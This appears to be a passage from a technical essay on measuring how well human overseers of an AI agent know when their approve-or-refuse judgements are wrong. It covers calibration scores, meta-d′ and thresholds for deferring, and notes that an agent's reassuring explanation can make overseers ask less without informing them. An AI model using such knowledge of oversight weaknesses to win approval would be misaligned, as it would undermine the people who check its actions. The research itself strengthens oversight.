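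Roelofs and colleagues found that bins with equal numbers of predictions give less biased results than bins of equal width. A simpler option is to have overseers choose from a few fixed answers, such as 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 100%, and to treat each answer as its own bin. Researchers then don't have to decide where to divide the bins, though chance still affects the results. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) points out that no method can reliably estimate a squared version of ECE from a limited sample without further assumptions. The Brier score needs no bins, but its three parts do if overseers can give any number, and Siegert warns that the parts may then not add up to the full score.

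### Hard cases and easy cases

People tend to be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. The nurses showed it, as did the young Russian adults in *Normative study of 500 general-knowledge of true-false questions for Russian young adults*. But the nurses' results may exaggerate it. Yang and colleagues classed a case as difficult if a standard warning score, calculated from the patient's vital signs, did not match the patient's later outcome. A nurse who reasoned well from the vital signs would tend to get those cases wrong.

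Michael, BenShushan and colleagues found the effect in 11 language models, the newest from 2025. They told each model a person's sex and current age, then asked it to guess the age at death and give the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years. For a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the true chance according to official life tables was 9.6%. For a margin of 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%.

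Their explanation is that difficulty affects accuracy more directly than it affects confidence. People become overconfident when a task gets harder and their confidence doesn't fall far enough, and underconfident when it gets easier and their confidence doesn't rise far enough. This explanation doesn't require any special bias in favour of oneself.

A is an extreme example. Suppose A and B judged the same cases and got the same ones right, and the 50 on which B said 90% were the easy ones. A, who said 70% throughout, was then 20 points underconfident on the easy cases and 20 points overconfident on the hard ones, despite being perfectly calibrated overall. The effect appears when the researcher sorts the cases by a difficulty that A could not see. In *Relation between Belief and Performance in Perceptual Decision Making*, Drugowitsch, Moreno-Bote and Pouget (2014) prove more generally that,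 in perceptual decisions, even someone with a correct model of the task will not usually have a belief that matches their success rate at each level of difficulty. They also show that the hard-easy effect could arise because people expect a different mix of difficulties from the one the researcher has chosen.

If overseers judge hard cases before an explanation and easier ones after it, their overconfidence will probably shrink even if the explanation was worthless. A trial of explanations therefore needs to use two equally difficult sets of cases, or give each set first to half of the overseers.

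An explanation that works also makes the cases easier to judge. If C learned enough to be right on 80 cases but still said 90% every time, the gap would halve from 20 points to 10. The smaller gap would not show that C had become better at knowing when to doubt a judgement.

### Anything that lowers confidence

A warning alone can improve the calibration scores of overconfident people. Suppose that C reads no explanation, only a notice saying that most people are too sure of themselves, and then says 80% every time instead of 90%. C's ECE falls from 0.20 to 0.10. If the notice led C to say 70%, C would be identical to A, with perfect calibration but no idea which judgements were wrong.

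The Brier score improves as well, from 0.25 to 0.22 at 80% and 0.21 at 70%. Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, restates a formula that shows why:

Brier = variance of (pᵢ − oᵢ) + gap²

Lowering every confidence rating by the same amount shrinks the squared gap, as long as it doesn't overshoot, and leaves the variance unchanged and resolution at zero. A proper scoring rule therefore encourages C to be honest, but a better score doesn't prove that C has learned anything about the cases.

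The same notice could harm people who were already well calibrated. If B began saying 80% instead of 90% on the easy cases, B's Brier score would rise from 0.17 to 0.175.

Warnings of this kind plausibly work on real people. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues cite evidence that people become less overconfident when asked to consider why they might be wrong or what information they lack. Those questions require more thought than a notice does, and the second could help overseers see which cases they know least about. But a researcher could ask either question without knowing anything about the decision.

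A trial of explanations can account for this by adding a group of overseers who get only the warning. If the gap between confidence and success rate shrinks as much in that group as in the group that reads the explanation, the smaller gap is no evidence that the explanation taught overseers anything about the cases.

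## Scoring whether confidence separates right from wrong judgements

A warning alone can improve calibration scores, so testing whether overseers are less confident in their wrong judgements than in their right ones also requires a measure of metacognitive sensitivity. Psychologists have devised many such measures. The newer ones remove influences that distort the older ones but need more data.

### Correlating confidence with being right

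Two of the older measures are correlations. Phi is the ordinary Pearson correlation between confidence and outcome, with a right judgement counting as 1 and a wrong one as 0. For gamma, the researcher pairs every right judgement with every wrong one. If R is the number of pairs in which the right judgement had more confidence, and W is the number in which the wrong one did, then

gamma = (R − W) / (R + W)

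Tied pairs do not count. Overseer B, who said 90% on 50 judgements (45 of them right) and 50% on the other 50 (25 right), has 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs. R is 45 × 25 = 1,125 and W is 25 × 5 = 125, so gamma is 0.80. Phi is 0.44. Gamma and phi are undefined for Overseers A and C, who gave the same rating every time, because both formulas give zero divided by zero.

Katyal and Fleming note that researchers can use these correlations with any task, but that both confuse metacognitive sensitivity with skill and with a general tendency to give high or low ratings. Suppose that an overseer has three degrees of certainty:

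| How the overseer feels | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sure | 19 | 1 |
| Fairly sure | 41 | 9 |
| Unsure | 15 | 15 |

The approval form has only two boxes, "confident" and "not confident". If the overseer ticks "confident" only when sure, gamma is 0.78 and phi is 0.23. If the overseer also ticks it when fairly sure, gamma falls to 0.71 and phi rises to 0.38. Both scores change even though the overseer knows just as much about their own mistakes in either case.

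### The type 2 ROC curve

Psychologists also call making a first-order judgement the type 1 task, and rating one's confidence in it the type 2 task. A type 2 ROC curve (short for receiver operating characteristic) shows how well someone does the type 2 task at every possible cut-off for confidence. To draw it, the researcher

1. picks a cut-off, such as "sure";
2. finds the share of right judgements that reach the cut-off, and the share of wrong judgements that do;
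3. plots the two shares as a point, with wrong judgements on the horizontal axis;
4. lowers the cut-off and repeats until every judgement is included.

The overseer in the table was "sure" of 25% of their right judgements (19 of 75) and 4% of their wrong ones (1 of 25). Lowering the cut-off to "fairly sure" raises these shares to 80% and 40%, and at "unsure" both are 100%. The curve plots the share of right judgements against the share of wrong ones at each cut-off. If confidence were unrelated to being right, the two shares would be equal at every cut-off and the points would lie on a diagonal line. The further the curve bows above the diagonal, the better the ratings separate right judgements from wrong ones.

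AUROC2, the area under this curve, equals the chance that a random right judgement was made with more confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. B's 1,125 favourable pairs and half of the 850 ties add up to 1,550 out of 2,100, or 0.74. A and C score 0.50, the same as chance, because all their pairs tie. If a notice led B to say 80% and 40% instead of 90% and 50%, B's AUROC2 would still be 0.74.

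An overseer who becomes more willing to call judgements "confident" moves along the curve without changing it. Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, therefore describes AUROC2 as insensitive to the level of people's ratings. That is only approximately true when the scale has few confidence levels. The overseer in the table has an AUROC2 of 0.73 when all three levels are recorded. With two levels, the curve has only one point between its ends, and the area is 0.61 if the overseer uses "confident" strictly and 0.70 if they use it generously. A scale with more levels reduces the problem.

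AUROC2 also depends on how good the overseer is at the task. Suppose B moves to a harder batch and is 90% sure of only 20 cases and gets 18 of them right. B guesses at the other 80, reports 50% confidence, and gets 40 right. B still knows exactly which judgements are guesses, but AUROC2 falls from 0.74 to 0.63. Guggenmos notes that the same would happen to anyone with perfect self-knowledge, since guesses are right only by chance.

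Researchers usually deal with this by making sure the groups they compare are equally good at the task. A trial of explanations can't do that, since a good explanation should make one group better at it.

### From d′ to meta-d′

To allow for skill, a researcher first has to measure it. Suppose that an overseer approves 84% of acceptable actions and 16% of unacceptable ones. The first figure is the hit rate and the second is the false alarm rate. The usual measure of skill in signal detection theory, the branch of statistics behind these methods, is

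d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0.99 for 84% and −0.99 for 16%, so d′ is about 2.0. An overseer who approves 98% of acceptable actions and 50% of unacceptable ones has almost the same d′. This overseer tells the two kinds of action apart about as well but is much more willing to approve.

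In the model behind d′, each proposal gives the overseer an impression of how acceptable it is. Impressions vary, but acceptable proposals make a better impression on average, and d′ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The overseer approves if the impression is above some boundary. An ideal observer bases confidence on the same impression and is more confident the further it lies from the boundary. For an ideal observer, skill fixes how well confidence can separate right from wrong judgements. These values are for someone with no leaning towards approval or refusal, who uses a finely graded confidence scale and sees equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable actions:

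| d′ | Proportion right | AUROC2 of an ideal observer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 1.4 | 76% | 0.72 |
| 2.0 | 84% | 0.80 |

Maniscalco and Lau's (2012) method estimates meta-d′, the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the overseer's confidence ratings. For example, an overseer with a d′ of 2.0 but an AUROC2 of only 0.72 has a meta-d′ of about 1.4. The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′, which is 0.70 here. An M-ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings reflect all the information behind the decisions.

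The M-ratio can also exceed 1 when people draw on additional information for their ratings, such as a hunch or further thought about the case (Fleming, 2017, *HMeta-d*). An office manager might approve a deletion, then remember the married couples who share an email address and give a low confidence rating. Her rating would use information that did not go into her decision.

### Fitting meta-d′ to a set of ratings

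Researchers fit meta-d′ to all the ratings and not just to the area under the curve. They start by counting how often the overseer gave each answer to each kind of case. Fleming gives an example set of counts, which could come from an overseer who reviewed 332 proposals:

| Proposal | Refuse, sure | Refuse, fairly sure | Refuse, unsure | Approve, unsure | Approve, fairly sure | Approve, sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
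| Unacceptable | 100 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Acceptable | 3 | 7 | 8 | 12 | 27 | 89 |

The overseer approved 88% of the acceptable proposals and 9% of the unacceptable ones, so d′ is about 2.5. To find meta-d′, a program tries many values for it and for the four thresholds that separate the levels of confidence (two for approvals and two for refusals). For each combination, the program calculates how often an ideal observer would give each confidence rating after right and wrong approvals and refusals, and it keeps the combination that makes the observed counts most likely. Throughout, the program holds the boundary between approving and refusing at the position implied by the overseer's decisions.

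The overseer made only 34 mistakes in 332 judgements, and was confident in just four of them. Smaller samples often contain no confident mistakes, and researchers then usually add a small amount, such as 0.25, to every count so that the program can produce an estimate. With little data, this can bias the estimate.

HMeta-d, the method in Fleming's paper, was designed for such situations. It analyses a whole group at once and assumes that the members' M-ratios are spread around a group average. It estimates that average and the individual values together, so it relies more on the group for people with little data of their own. It needs no padding, and it produces a range of plausible values instead of a single number.

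Fleming tested HMeta-d on simulated groups of 20 people whose true M-ratio was known. With fewer than about 200 judgements per person, the older fitting methods too often indicated a difference from the true value when there was none. HMeta-d kept these false positives under control with at least 50 judgements per person.

HMeta-d has limits that matter for trials of explanations. Fleming warns researchers not to use the individual values in an ordinary significance test, because the method makes them depend on one another. Guggenmos adds that values from separately fitted studies are not comparable. In 2021 Guggenmos also knew of no version for designs that compare people both with themselves and with another group. A trial that tests overseers before and after an explanation, with a comparison group that gets none, has that design.

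### How well the measures work

*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compared 17 measures on six large datasets. Participants made simple visual decisions, such as which of two squares contained more dots, and rated their confidence each time.

To check that the measures respond to sensitivity, Rahnev lowered some confidence ratings by one point after right answers and raised some by one point after wrong ones. All 17 measures fell, as expected. In one dataset, altering 2% of the ratings lowered average meta-d′ from 1.14 to 0.98, and altering 6% lowered it to 0.72. The drop was easier to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations when there were more judgements. Altering 2% of the ratings moved the average measure by about a third of a standard deviation with 50 judgements and by a full standard deviation with 400.

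Rahnev then checked how much each measure changed when only task difficulty or the general level of confidence changed. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Measure | Effect of easier cases | Effect of higher confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Phi | +1.34 | +0.81 |
| Gamma | +2.95 | −0.61 |
| AUROC2 | +2.29 | +0.51 |
| Meta-d′ | +2.47 | +0.44 |
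| Meta-d′ minus d′ | −0.58 | +0.43 |
| M-ratio | −0.18 | +0.27 |

Phi and gamma move in opposite directions as confidence rises, just as they did for the overseer with the two-box form. The M-ratio is much less sensitive to difficulty than the other measures, but it falls slightly as the task gets easier. Guggenmos found a similar fall in a public collection of 145 confidence studies. An explanation that makes a task easier could therefore lower the M-ratio a little without harming anyone's self-knowledge. Subtracting d′ from meta-d′ corrects for skill so poorly that both researchers advise against using it for this.

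They also tested whether the same person gets the same score twice on each measure. Split-half reliability compares scores from odd-numbered and even-numbered judgements in the same data. Test-retest reliability compares scores from different days. A value of 1 is perfect agreement, and researchers often treat anything below 0.5 as poor.

| Judgements behind each score | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
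| Split-half, average of the 17 measures | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Test-retest, M-ratio | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.42 |

A person's M-ratio on one day therefore poorly predicts their M-ratio on another, even with 400 judgements on each day. The older measures were more reliable, but perhaps only because they partly measure skill, which is more stable (d′ had a test-retest reliability of 0.84 at 400 judgements). The test-retest results come from a single dataset of 70 people, so they need repeating.

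This is a serious problem for an organisation that wants to certify individual overseers as good judges of their own decisions, but less so for a trial of explanations. Rahnev points out that a measure can be unreliable partly because people differ little from one another, which does no harm when each person's results are compared with their own earlier ones. Rahnev recommends at least 100 judgements per person for such comparisons and ideally 400 or more for studies of individual differences.

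Guggenmos recommends at least 400 trials per participant in general, because the M-ratio's split-half reliability was 0.6 or less in studies with fewer. Guggenmos calls this test-retest reliability, but the two halves came from the same data. Rahnev suggests that mixing several experimental conditions in many of those studies lowered the reliability.

Extreme M-ratios are another problem. Among people in the collection who had made at least 400 judgements, 2.4% had a negative value and 4% had one above 1.5. In studies with fewer than 200 judgements, the figures were 4% and 10%. For studies with fewer than 600 judgements per person, Guggenmos suggests counting any value below 0 as 0 and any value above 1.6 as 1.6.

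Researchers can make the M-ratio more reliable by using moderately difficult cases and by collecting the decision and the confidence in a single answer. In Guggenmos's simulations with 400 to 600 judgements, reliability was about 0.4 at 60% accuracy and about 0.8 at 80% accuracy. Studies that used a single answer had an average reliability of 0.83, against 0.51 for studies that asked for confidence afterwards. Overseers could give both by marking one scale from "certainly refuse" to "certainly approve".

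### People with advice from humans or AI

Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, measured meta-d′ in a situation close to oversight. They showed 295 people 80 faces and asked whether each was real or computer-generated, and how confident they were on a scale from 1 to 5. Each face came with a prediction. Some participants believed the predictions came from people and others believed they came from an AI system, but the researchers had made them all up, and half were wrong. On average, participants agreed with 76% of correct predictions and 43% of incorrect ones.

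| Supposed source of the predictions | d′ | Meta-d′ | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| AI | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

The last column is the M-ratio, meta-d′ divided by d′. The typical M-ratio in Guggenmos's collection was about 0.8. Participants were more often right when they were more confident, and Pearson and colleagues conclude that they had fair insight into their decisions. But the meta-d′ values suggest that participants' confidence ratings reflected very little of what they knew.

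Pearson and colleagues define hits and false alarms unusually. A hit is a right answer when the prediction was right, and a false alarm is a wrong answer when the prediction was wrong, so in both cases the participant agreed with the prediction. Their d′ therefore measures how well people told good advice from bad, although the paper describes it as the ability to tell real faces from artificial ones. This makes the study more relevant to oversight, where overseers must approve good proposals and refuse bad ones. But the ratios in the last column are meaningful only if meta-d′ uses the same definitions.

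The study also falls short of both of Rahnev's recommendations for a stable M-ratio. Participants made only 80 judgements each, and they were right 66% of the time, when Rahnev suggests aiming for more than 69%. No one rated their confidence without seeing predictions, so it is unclear whether the advice weakened people's self-knowledge or whether it would have been just as poor without advice.

### Which oversight tasks fit

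Meta-d′ requires two kinds of case and two possible answers. Approving or refusing proposals fits if someone can later establish which proposals were acceptable. Overseers can also defer or ask for more information, neither of which is a verdict, so a researcher should get a provisional "approve" or "refuse" and a confidence rating on every case before the overseer defers. Otherwise the data will omit the cases the overseer doubted most, and the score will be a poor measure of whether those doubts were justified.

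Proposals also differ in difficulty, which can inflate the M-ratio. If half of an agent's proposals are obviously fine and the other half are baffling, an overseer can be confident about the easy half and unsure about the hard half without any insight into their own reasoning. Rahnev recommends using cases of a single difficulty where possible. Using equally difficult sets of cases, as a calibration trial has to, does not fully solve the problem, because an explanation might make the easy cases easier and leave the hard ones as they were.

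Many questions that researchers ask about explanations have open-ended answers, such as "How does the agent decide that two records belong to the same customer?" Meta-d′ does not work for these questions. There are no two classes of question to tell apart, so a researcher who wants a d′ has to calculate it from whether the answers were right. Meta-d′ is calculated from the same information, so the M-ratio is close to 1 whatever the quality of the confidence ratings. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) shows this problem in language models' answers to trivia questions.

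AUROC2 works for open-ended answers because it only requires each answer to be right or wrong. Cacioli also uses a measure from information theory, which gives the share of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right that the confidence rating removes:

share = information that confidence gives about being right / total uncertainty about being right

Both quantities are in bits. Someone who knows only that B is right 70% of the time has 0.88 bits of uncertainty about whether any one judgement is right. Also knowing B's rating lowers this to 0.73 bits on average, a reduction of 0.15 bits, or 17%. A's and C's ratings don't reduce the uncertainty at all. For the four language models that Cacioli tested on one set of trivia questions, confidence reduced uncertainty by between 15% and 30%. Small samples make the percentage look too high, so Cacioli shuffled the confidence values at random,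 measured how much information they still appeared to carry, and subtracted it.

That study also shows that marking errors can change which model's confidence appears most informative. In an earlier version, the least accurate model ranked first. The program that marked the answers had rejected many correct ones, often because the right answer was inside a longer sentence. For one model, it rejected 53% of the answers that human markers accepted. After Cacioli fixed this, the model that had ranked first dropped to third. Researchers who mark overseers' written answers should expect similar marking errors.

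Overseers can also be AI systems, which can judge thousands of cases. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) had three language models make at least 10,000 judgements on each of three two-choice tasks. One task was to detect whether somebody had removed the word "the" from a sentence. GPT-5's d′ on this task was more than twice that of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp or Mistral-Medium-2508. Its M-ratio was also somewhat higher, but the difference was too small for the researchers to conclude that it mattered in practice. GPT-5's confidence would be a much better guide to its mistakes on this task mainly because it was better at the task. Readers of a study that reported only AUROC2 could mistake that advantage for better self-knowledge.

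### Few cases and fewer mistakes

Human overseers judge far fewer than 10,000 proposals, and competent ones rarely make mistakes. Every measure in this section compares right judgements with wrong ones, so AUROC2 is undefined for an overseer who makes no mistakes.

When an overseer makes few mistakes, a single confidence rating can move AUROC2 from a perfect 1 to 0.5, the same as chance. Suppose the office manager reviews 40 proposals in a month and gets two wrong. If she was 60% sure of both mistakes and at least 70% sure of everything else, her AUROC2 is 1. If she had instead been 100% sure of one of the mistakes, and no more than 90% sure of any correct decision, it would be 0.5.

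Scoring more cases makes an AUROC2 estimate more precise, but only slowly. By a standard approximation, an AUROC2 of 0.74 has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.10 for B, who made 30 mistakes in 100 judgements. For an overseer with the same AUROC2 who made five mistakes in 100, the margin is about ±0.19, which gives an interval from 0.55 to 0.93.

Measures that depend on d′ have a further problem, because a good agent makes few unacceptable proposals. Suppose that only five of the 100 were unacceptable, and the overseer refused them all. The false alarm rate is zero and d′ is infinite. If overseers rate themselves only "sure" or "unsure", adding 0.25 to every count to keep d′ finite turns the false alarm rate into 0.5 out of 6, or 8%. If 50 had been unacceptable and the overseer had refused them all, the same correction would give 1%. That difference alone raises d′ by almost 1, although the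 overseer refused every unacceptable proposal in both cases.

Researchers often avoid these problems by leaving such people out. Rahnev excluded anyone who was right less than 60% or more than 95% of the time, and anyone who gave the same answer in more than 85% of cases. An overseer who rightly approves nine out of ten proposals from a reliable agent would have been excluded. The evidence that these measures work therefore comes from people who were often wrong, and from visual tasks with no explanations to understand.

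An organisation can get better data by testing overseers on a prepared set of proposals. About half should be unacceptable, and they should be hard enough that overseers judge roughly 80% correctly. With 100 proposals, each person would make about 20 mistakes. Writing 100 realistic proposals takes work, and overseers may be more suspicious than in their normal jobs when half the proposals are bad, so the results may overstate how well they would do with real ones.

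### Choosing a measure

The right measure depends on what the researcher wants to know. Suppose an explanation raises the office manager's d′ from 1.0 to 2.0 and her meta-d′ from 0.7 to 1.4. Her AUROC2 rises from about 0.61 to about 0.72, so her doubts are now a better guide to which approvals need a second look. Her M-ratio stays at 0.7 because her self-knowledge has improved only as much as we would expect from her better judgement of the agent's proposals. A researcher who reported only the M-ratio would conclude that nothing had changed.

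| What the researcher wants to know | What to report | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an overseer's doubts are useful for choosing cases to check | AUROC2 | Dozens of mistakes, and a scale with several steps |
| Whether self-knowledge improved by more than the gain in skill | M-ratio, next to d′ and AUROC2 | Approve-or-refuse verdicts, at least 100 per person each time, and a d′ above 1 |
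| The same, with 50 to 200 verdicts per person | The group's M-ratio from HMeta-d | A simple design, with no conclusions about individuals |
| Whether people know which of their open-ended answers are right | AUROC2, or the share of uncertainty that confidence removes | Reliable marking |
| How an overseer is doing in daily work | No score, but a review of each confident mistake | A record of confidence at the time of each decision |

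*METASIGNAL* (Ranjan, Makwana and colleagues, 2026) provides a free Python package that takes a list of cases, decisions and ratings and computes all 17 measures Rahnev compared. The package handles only two-choice tasks, and Ranjan and colleagues warn that the ratio measures can become unstable when there are few judgements or when people rarely use some of the confidence levels. Chance can affect the estimates even in a large sample. In the paper's simulation of 800 judgements by an ideal observer, whose true M-ratio is 1, the package gives 0.955.

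## When confidence should lead an overseer to approve, refuse, defer or ask

One way to measure the value of an overseer's self-knowledge is to score its decisions. Suppose an overseer earns 1 point for a right judgement, loses 4 for a wrong one, and earns nothing for asking someone else. An overseer who is right with probability p can expect p − 4(1 − p), or 5p − 4, points from acting. This is positive only if p is above 0.8, so overseers should act when they are more than 80% confident and ask otherwise.

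Overseers A, B and C from the calibration example are each right on 70 of 100 cases. A always says 70%, C always says 90%, and B says 90% on half the cases and 50% on the rest. If all three follow the rule, they earn very different amounts:

| Overseer | Cases acted on | Right | Wrong | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 50 | 45 | 5 | 25 |
| C | 100 | 70 | 30 | −50 |

Because the three are equally skilled, their scores differ only because of their confidence. A is well calibrated and so avoids C's loss of 50 points, but never finds a case worth acting on. B earns another 25 points by knowing which cases are safer.

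B needs calibration as well as sensitivity. If B said 95% and 85% instead of 90% and 50%, B's AUROC2 would still be 0.74, but B would act on every case and lose 50 points, as C does. A manager who had B's record could fix this by telling B to act only on the 95% cases. No such instruction would help C, because C gives every case the same rating.

The value of B's self-knowledge also depends on the penalty for a mistake. If the penalty were 1 point, B would earn 40 points by acting on either everything or just the surer half. If it were more than 9 points, even the surer half would lose points on average, and B would do best to ask every time. An explanation could therefore improve an overseer's confidence ratings without improving any decision.

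### A rule for approving, refusing and asking

In oversight, a wrong approval and a wrong refusal rarely cost the same. Let q be the probability that a proposed action is acceptable, L the cost of approving an unacceptable action, G the cost of refusing an acceptable one, and c the cost of asking. Right decisions cost nothing. If asking always settles the matter, the expected costs are

- L(1 − q) for approving,
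- Gq for refusing,
- c for asking.

Approving has a lower expected loss than asking if q is above 1 − c/L. Refusing has a lower expected loss than asking if q is below c/G. The overseer should ask if q is between those two thresholds.

Suppose that wrongly deleting the customer records would cost the office manager's company 20, keeping the duplicates would cost 4, and an hour of a colleague's time costs 1. She should approve if she is more than 95% confident that deletion is right, refuse if she is less than 25% confident, and ask in between. At 70%, the expected cost is 6 for approving, 2.8 for refusing and 1 for asking, so she should ask.

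These thresholds apply to q, the probability that the action is acceptable, which can differ from the overseer's confidence in their verdict. An overseer who is 70% confident in refusing has a q of 0.3. With the costs above, an overseer needs 95% confidence to approve but only 75% to refuse, so a single confidence cut-off would be wrong for one of the two verdicts.

The thresholds depend on L, G and c. If the agent archived the records for a month instead of deleting them, L might fall to 3, and the manager could approve at any confidence above 0.67. Asking isn't worthwhile at any level of confidence when c is above LG/(L + G), which is 3.3 with the original values. The manager should then approve above L/(L + G), or 0.83, and refuse below it.

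The example that gives 1 point for being right, −4 for a mistake and 0 for asking is a special case. A mistake scores 5 points less than being right and asking scores 1 point less, so L and G are both 5, c is 1, and the thresholds are 0.8 and 0.2.

### The reject option

Computer scientists call a classifier's ability to leave a case undecided the reject option. The idea goes back to Chow (1957), who wanted the best possible system for recognising characters and gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes when every error has a penalty of 1 and every rejection a penalty of c. The classifier should accept a case if the probability of the positive class is above 1 − c, refuse it if the probability is below c, and leave it undecided if the probability is in between.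 This is the overseer's rule with L and G both equal to 1. According to *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), the penalty for rejecting must lie between the penalties for a right and a wrong prediction, since if it were lower than the penalty for a right prediction, the best policy would be to reject every case.

Chow's rule doesn't require exact probabilities. If c is 0.2, a classifier can accept at any probability above 0.8, whether the true figure is 0.88 or 0.96. Overseers likewise need to be accurate mainly near their thresholds. With the office manager's costs, saying 97% when the true figure is 99% does no harm, although ECE would count the difference. If she says 96% about a type of proposal that is acceptable only 80% of the time, each approval costs 4 on average, when asking would have cost 1. The opposite mistake costs less. If she says 90% when the true figure is 99%,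 she asks at a cost of 1, when approving would have had an expected cost of 0.2.

Such errors undermine Chow's rule in machines too. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow assumed complete knowledge of the probabilities, which designers of real systems usually lack. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities are wrong, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. Tortorella's method, published in 2000, sets the thresholds from the classifier's ROC curve.

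An organisation could do the same for an overseer who has a long enough record. If the office manager's approvals turn out well 95% of the time only when she reports 99% confidence, her threshold for approving is 99%, whatever the formula gives. Her threshold for refusing needs a separate check, because she may be overconfident when approving but not when refusing.

### When asking helps only a little

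An overseer who asks a colleague may get a wrong answer, just as a doctor who orders a test may get a wrong result. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) addresses the doctor's choice between withholding treatment, ordering a test, and treating without testing. It derives one threshold between withholding and testing and another between testing and treating. Both depend on the test's reliability and risks and on the treatment's benefits and risks.

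Suppose that a colleague gives the right verdict with probability r on good and bad proposals alike, and makes mistakes independently of the overseer. An overseer who asks and follows the advice can expect a cost of

c + (1 − r) × [Gq + L(1 − q)]

The second part is the cost of the colleague's mistakes. With L = 20, G = 4 and c = 1, the thresholds become:

| How often the colleague is right | Refuse below | Approve above |
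|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| 90% | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| 70% | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 65% or less | 0.83 | 0.83 |

As the colleague becomes less reliable, asking is worthwhile in fewer cases. An overseer who puts q at 0.6 should ask a colleague who is right 90% of the time, but refuse if the colleague is right only 80% of the time. If the colleague is right less than 65% of the time, asking is never worthwhile.

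Advice is worth seeking only if it could change the decision. Suppose the office manager is 97% sure that a deletion is acceptable, and a colleague who is right 80% of the time objects. Her probability should fall to 89%, which is still above the 83% threshold for approving rather than refusing. She would approve whatever the colleague said, so she shouldn't ask.

The table probably overstates how useful colleagues are, because their mistakes are rarely independent of the overseer's. If the agent's explanation is misleading, a colleague who reads the same explanation may be misled in the same way. The office manager would do better to ask someone who can check the records directly.

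### A colleague, a safe default or the AI

Instead of deferring to a colleague, an overseer can choose a safe default, meaning an action that leads to about the same loss whether or not the proposal was good. For example, the office manager could hide the supposed duplicates for 90 days and delete them only if nobody misses them. If the storage and clutter amount to a loss of 0.5, that figure replaces c in the rule, and she should use the default whenever q is between 0.125 and 0.975. Refusing is not always a safe default, because refusing a necessary security update leaves the system exposed.

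Deferring to the agent that made the proposal is the same as approving it. The agent's record should already be part of q. If 97% of its similar proposals have been acceptable, and the overseer has learned nothing from its explanation, then q is 0.97 and approving is the right decision. But this overseer cannot notice when a proposal differs from the ones behind that record. The overseer can defer to a different AI system as to a colleague, but the two systems may make the same mistakes if they use the same model.

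Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied how well people judge when to let an AI act by itself. In trivia tournaments, 23 experienced players formed nine teams, and each team chose two AI teammates for every game. Each AI could answer for the team unless the team muted it for the rest of the game. A wrong answer given before the end of the question lost the team 5 points and barred all its members from that question.

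Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting the AI than they would have by leaving it on. Those eight captured 79% of the gain they could have made by knowing in advance how every question would go. But only 9% of muting decisions came at the best moment, and 73% came too late, when the AI might already have lost points. The AI's recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of muting, and a team that relies on it has to see some mistakes before it acts. Muting applies to every remaining question, whereas in other experiments, such as *Knowing (Not) to Know*, people handed individual cases to an AI.

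### Scoring the decision to ask

A researcher can also measure self-knowledge by looking at which cases overseers ask about. This again requires overseers to give a provisional verdict on every case, including those they pass on. The researcher then compares how often overseers asked about cases they would have got wrong with how often they asked about cases they would have got right.

B asked about 25 of 30 wrong judgements (83%) and 25 of 70 right ones (36%). A asked about every judgement and C about none, so each asked at the same rate whether right or wrong. B has only two levels of confidence and asks at the lower one, so B's two rates give the same information as the type 2 ROC curve.

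Suppose B reads one of two explanations and then judges 100 similar cases at the original payoffs. One explanation only makes B more confident, and the other teaches B something.

| | Asked about wrong judgements | Asked about right judgements | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| B without an explanation | 25 of 30 | 25 of 70 | 25 |
| After the reassuring explanation | 10 of 30 | 10 of 70 | −20 |
| After the instructive explanation | 16 of 20 | 14 of 80 | 50 |

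Both explanations make B ask less often, which an organisation might welcome because it saves time. After the reassuring explanation, B earns 45 fewer points than before, because B acts on 20 wrong judgements instead of 5. After the instructive one, B asks about wrong judgements almost as often as before (80% instead of 83%), and almost all the questions B no longer asks are about cases B would have got right.

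The two rates don't take account of the stakes, so a researcher should also report the points or losses. An overseer who asks about the right cases may still ask far too often when little is at stake. The researcher should also allow for other reasons to ask. Someone who is sure of a case may ask about it to check whether the adviser can be trusted, and that question will count against them.

Overseers may also be careless with a provisional verdict if they expect to pass the case on. *Confidence, advice seeking and changes of mind in decision making* (Pescetelli, Hauperich and Yeung, 2021) describes a way to discourage this. In the study, 24 people decided which of two boxes contained more dots and marked their answer and confidence together on a single scale, from "certainly left" to "certainly right". In half of the blocks, they could pay 1 point for advice. In the other half, advice was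 free but came on only 80% of trials, and on the rest their first answer was final. A trial of oversight could likewise leave some questions unanswered, using prepared proposals so that this does no damage.

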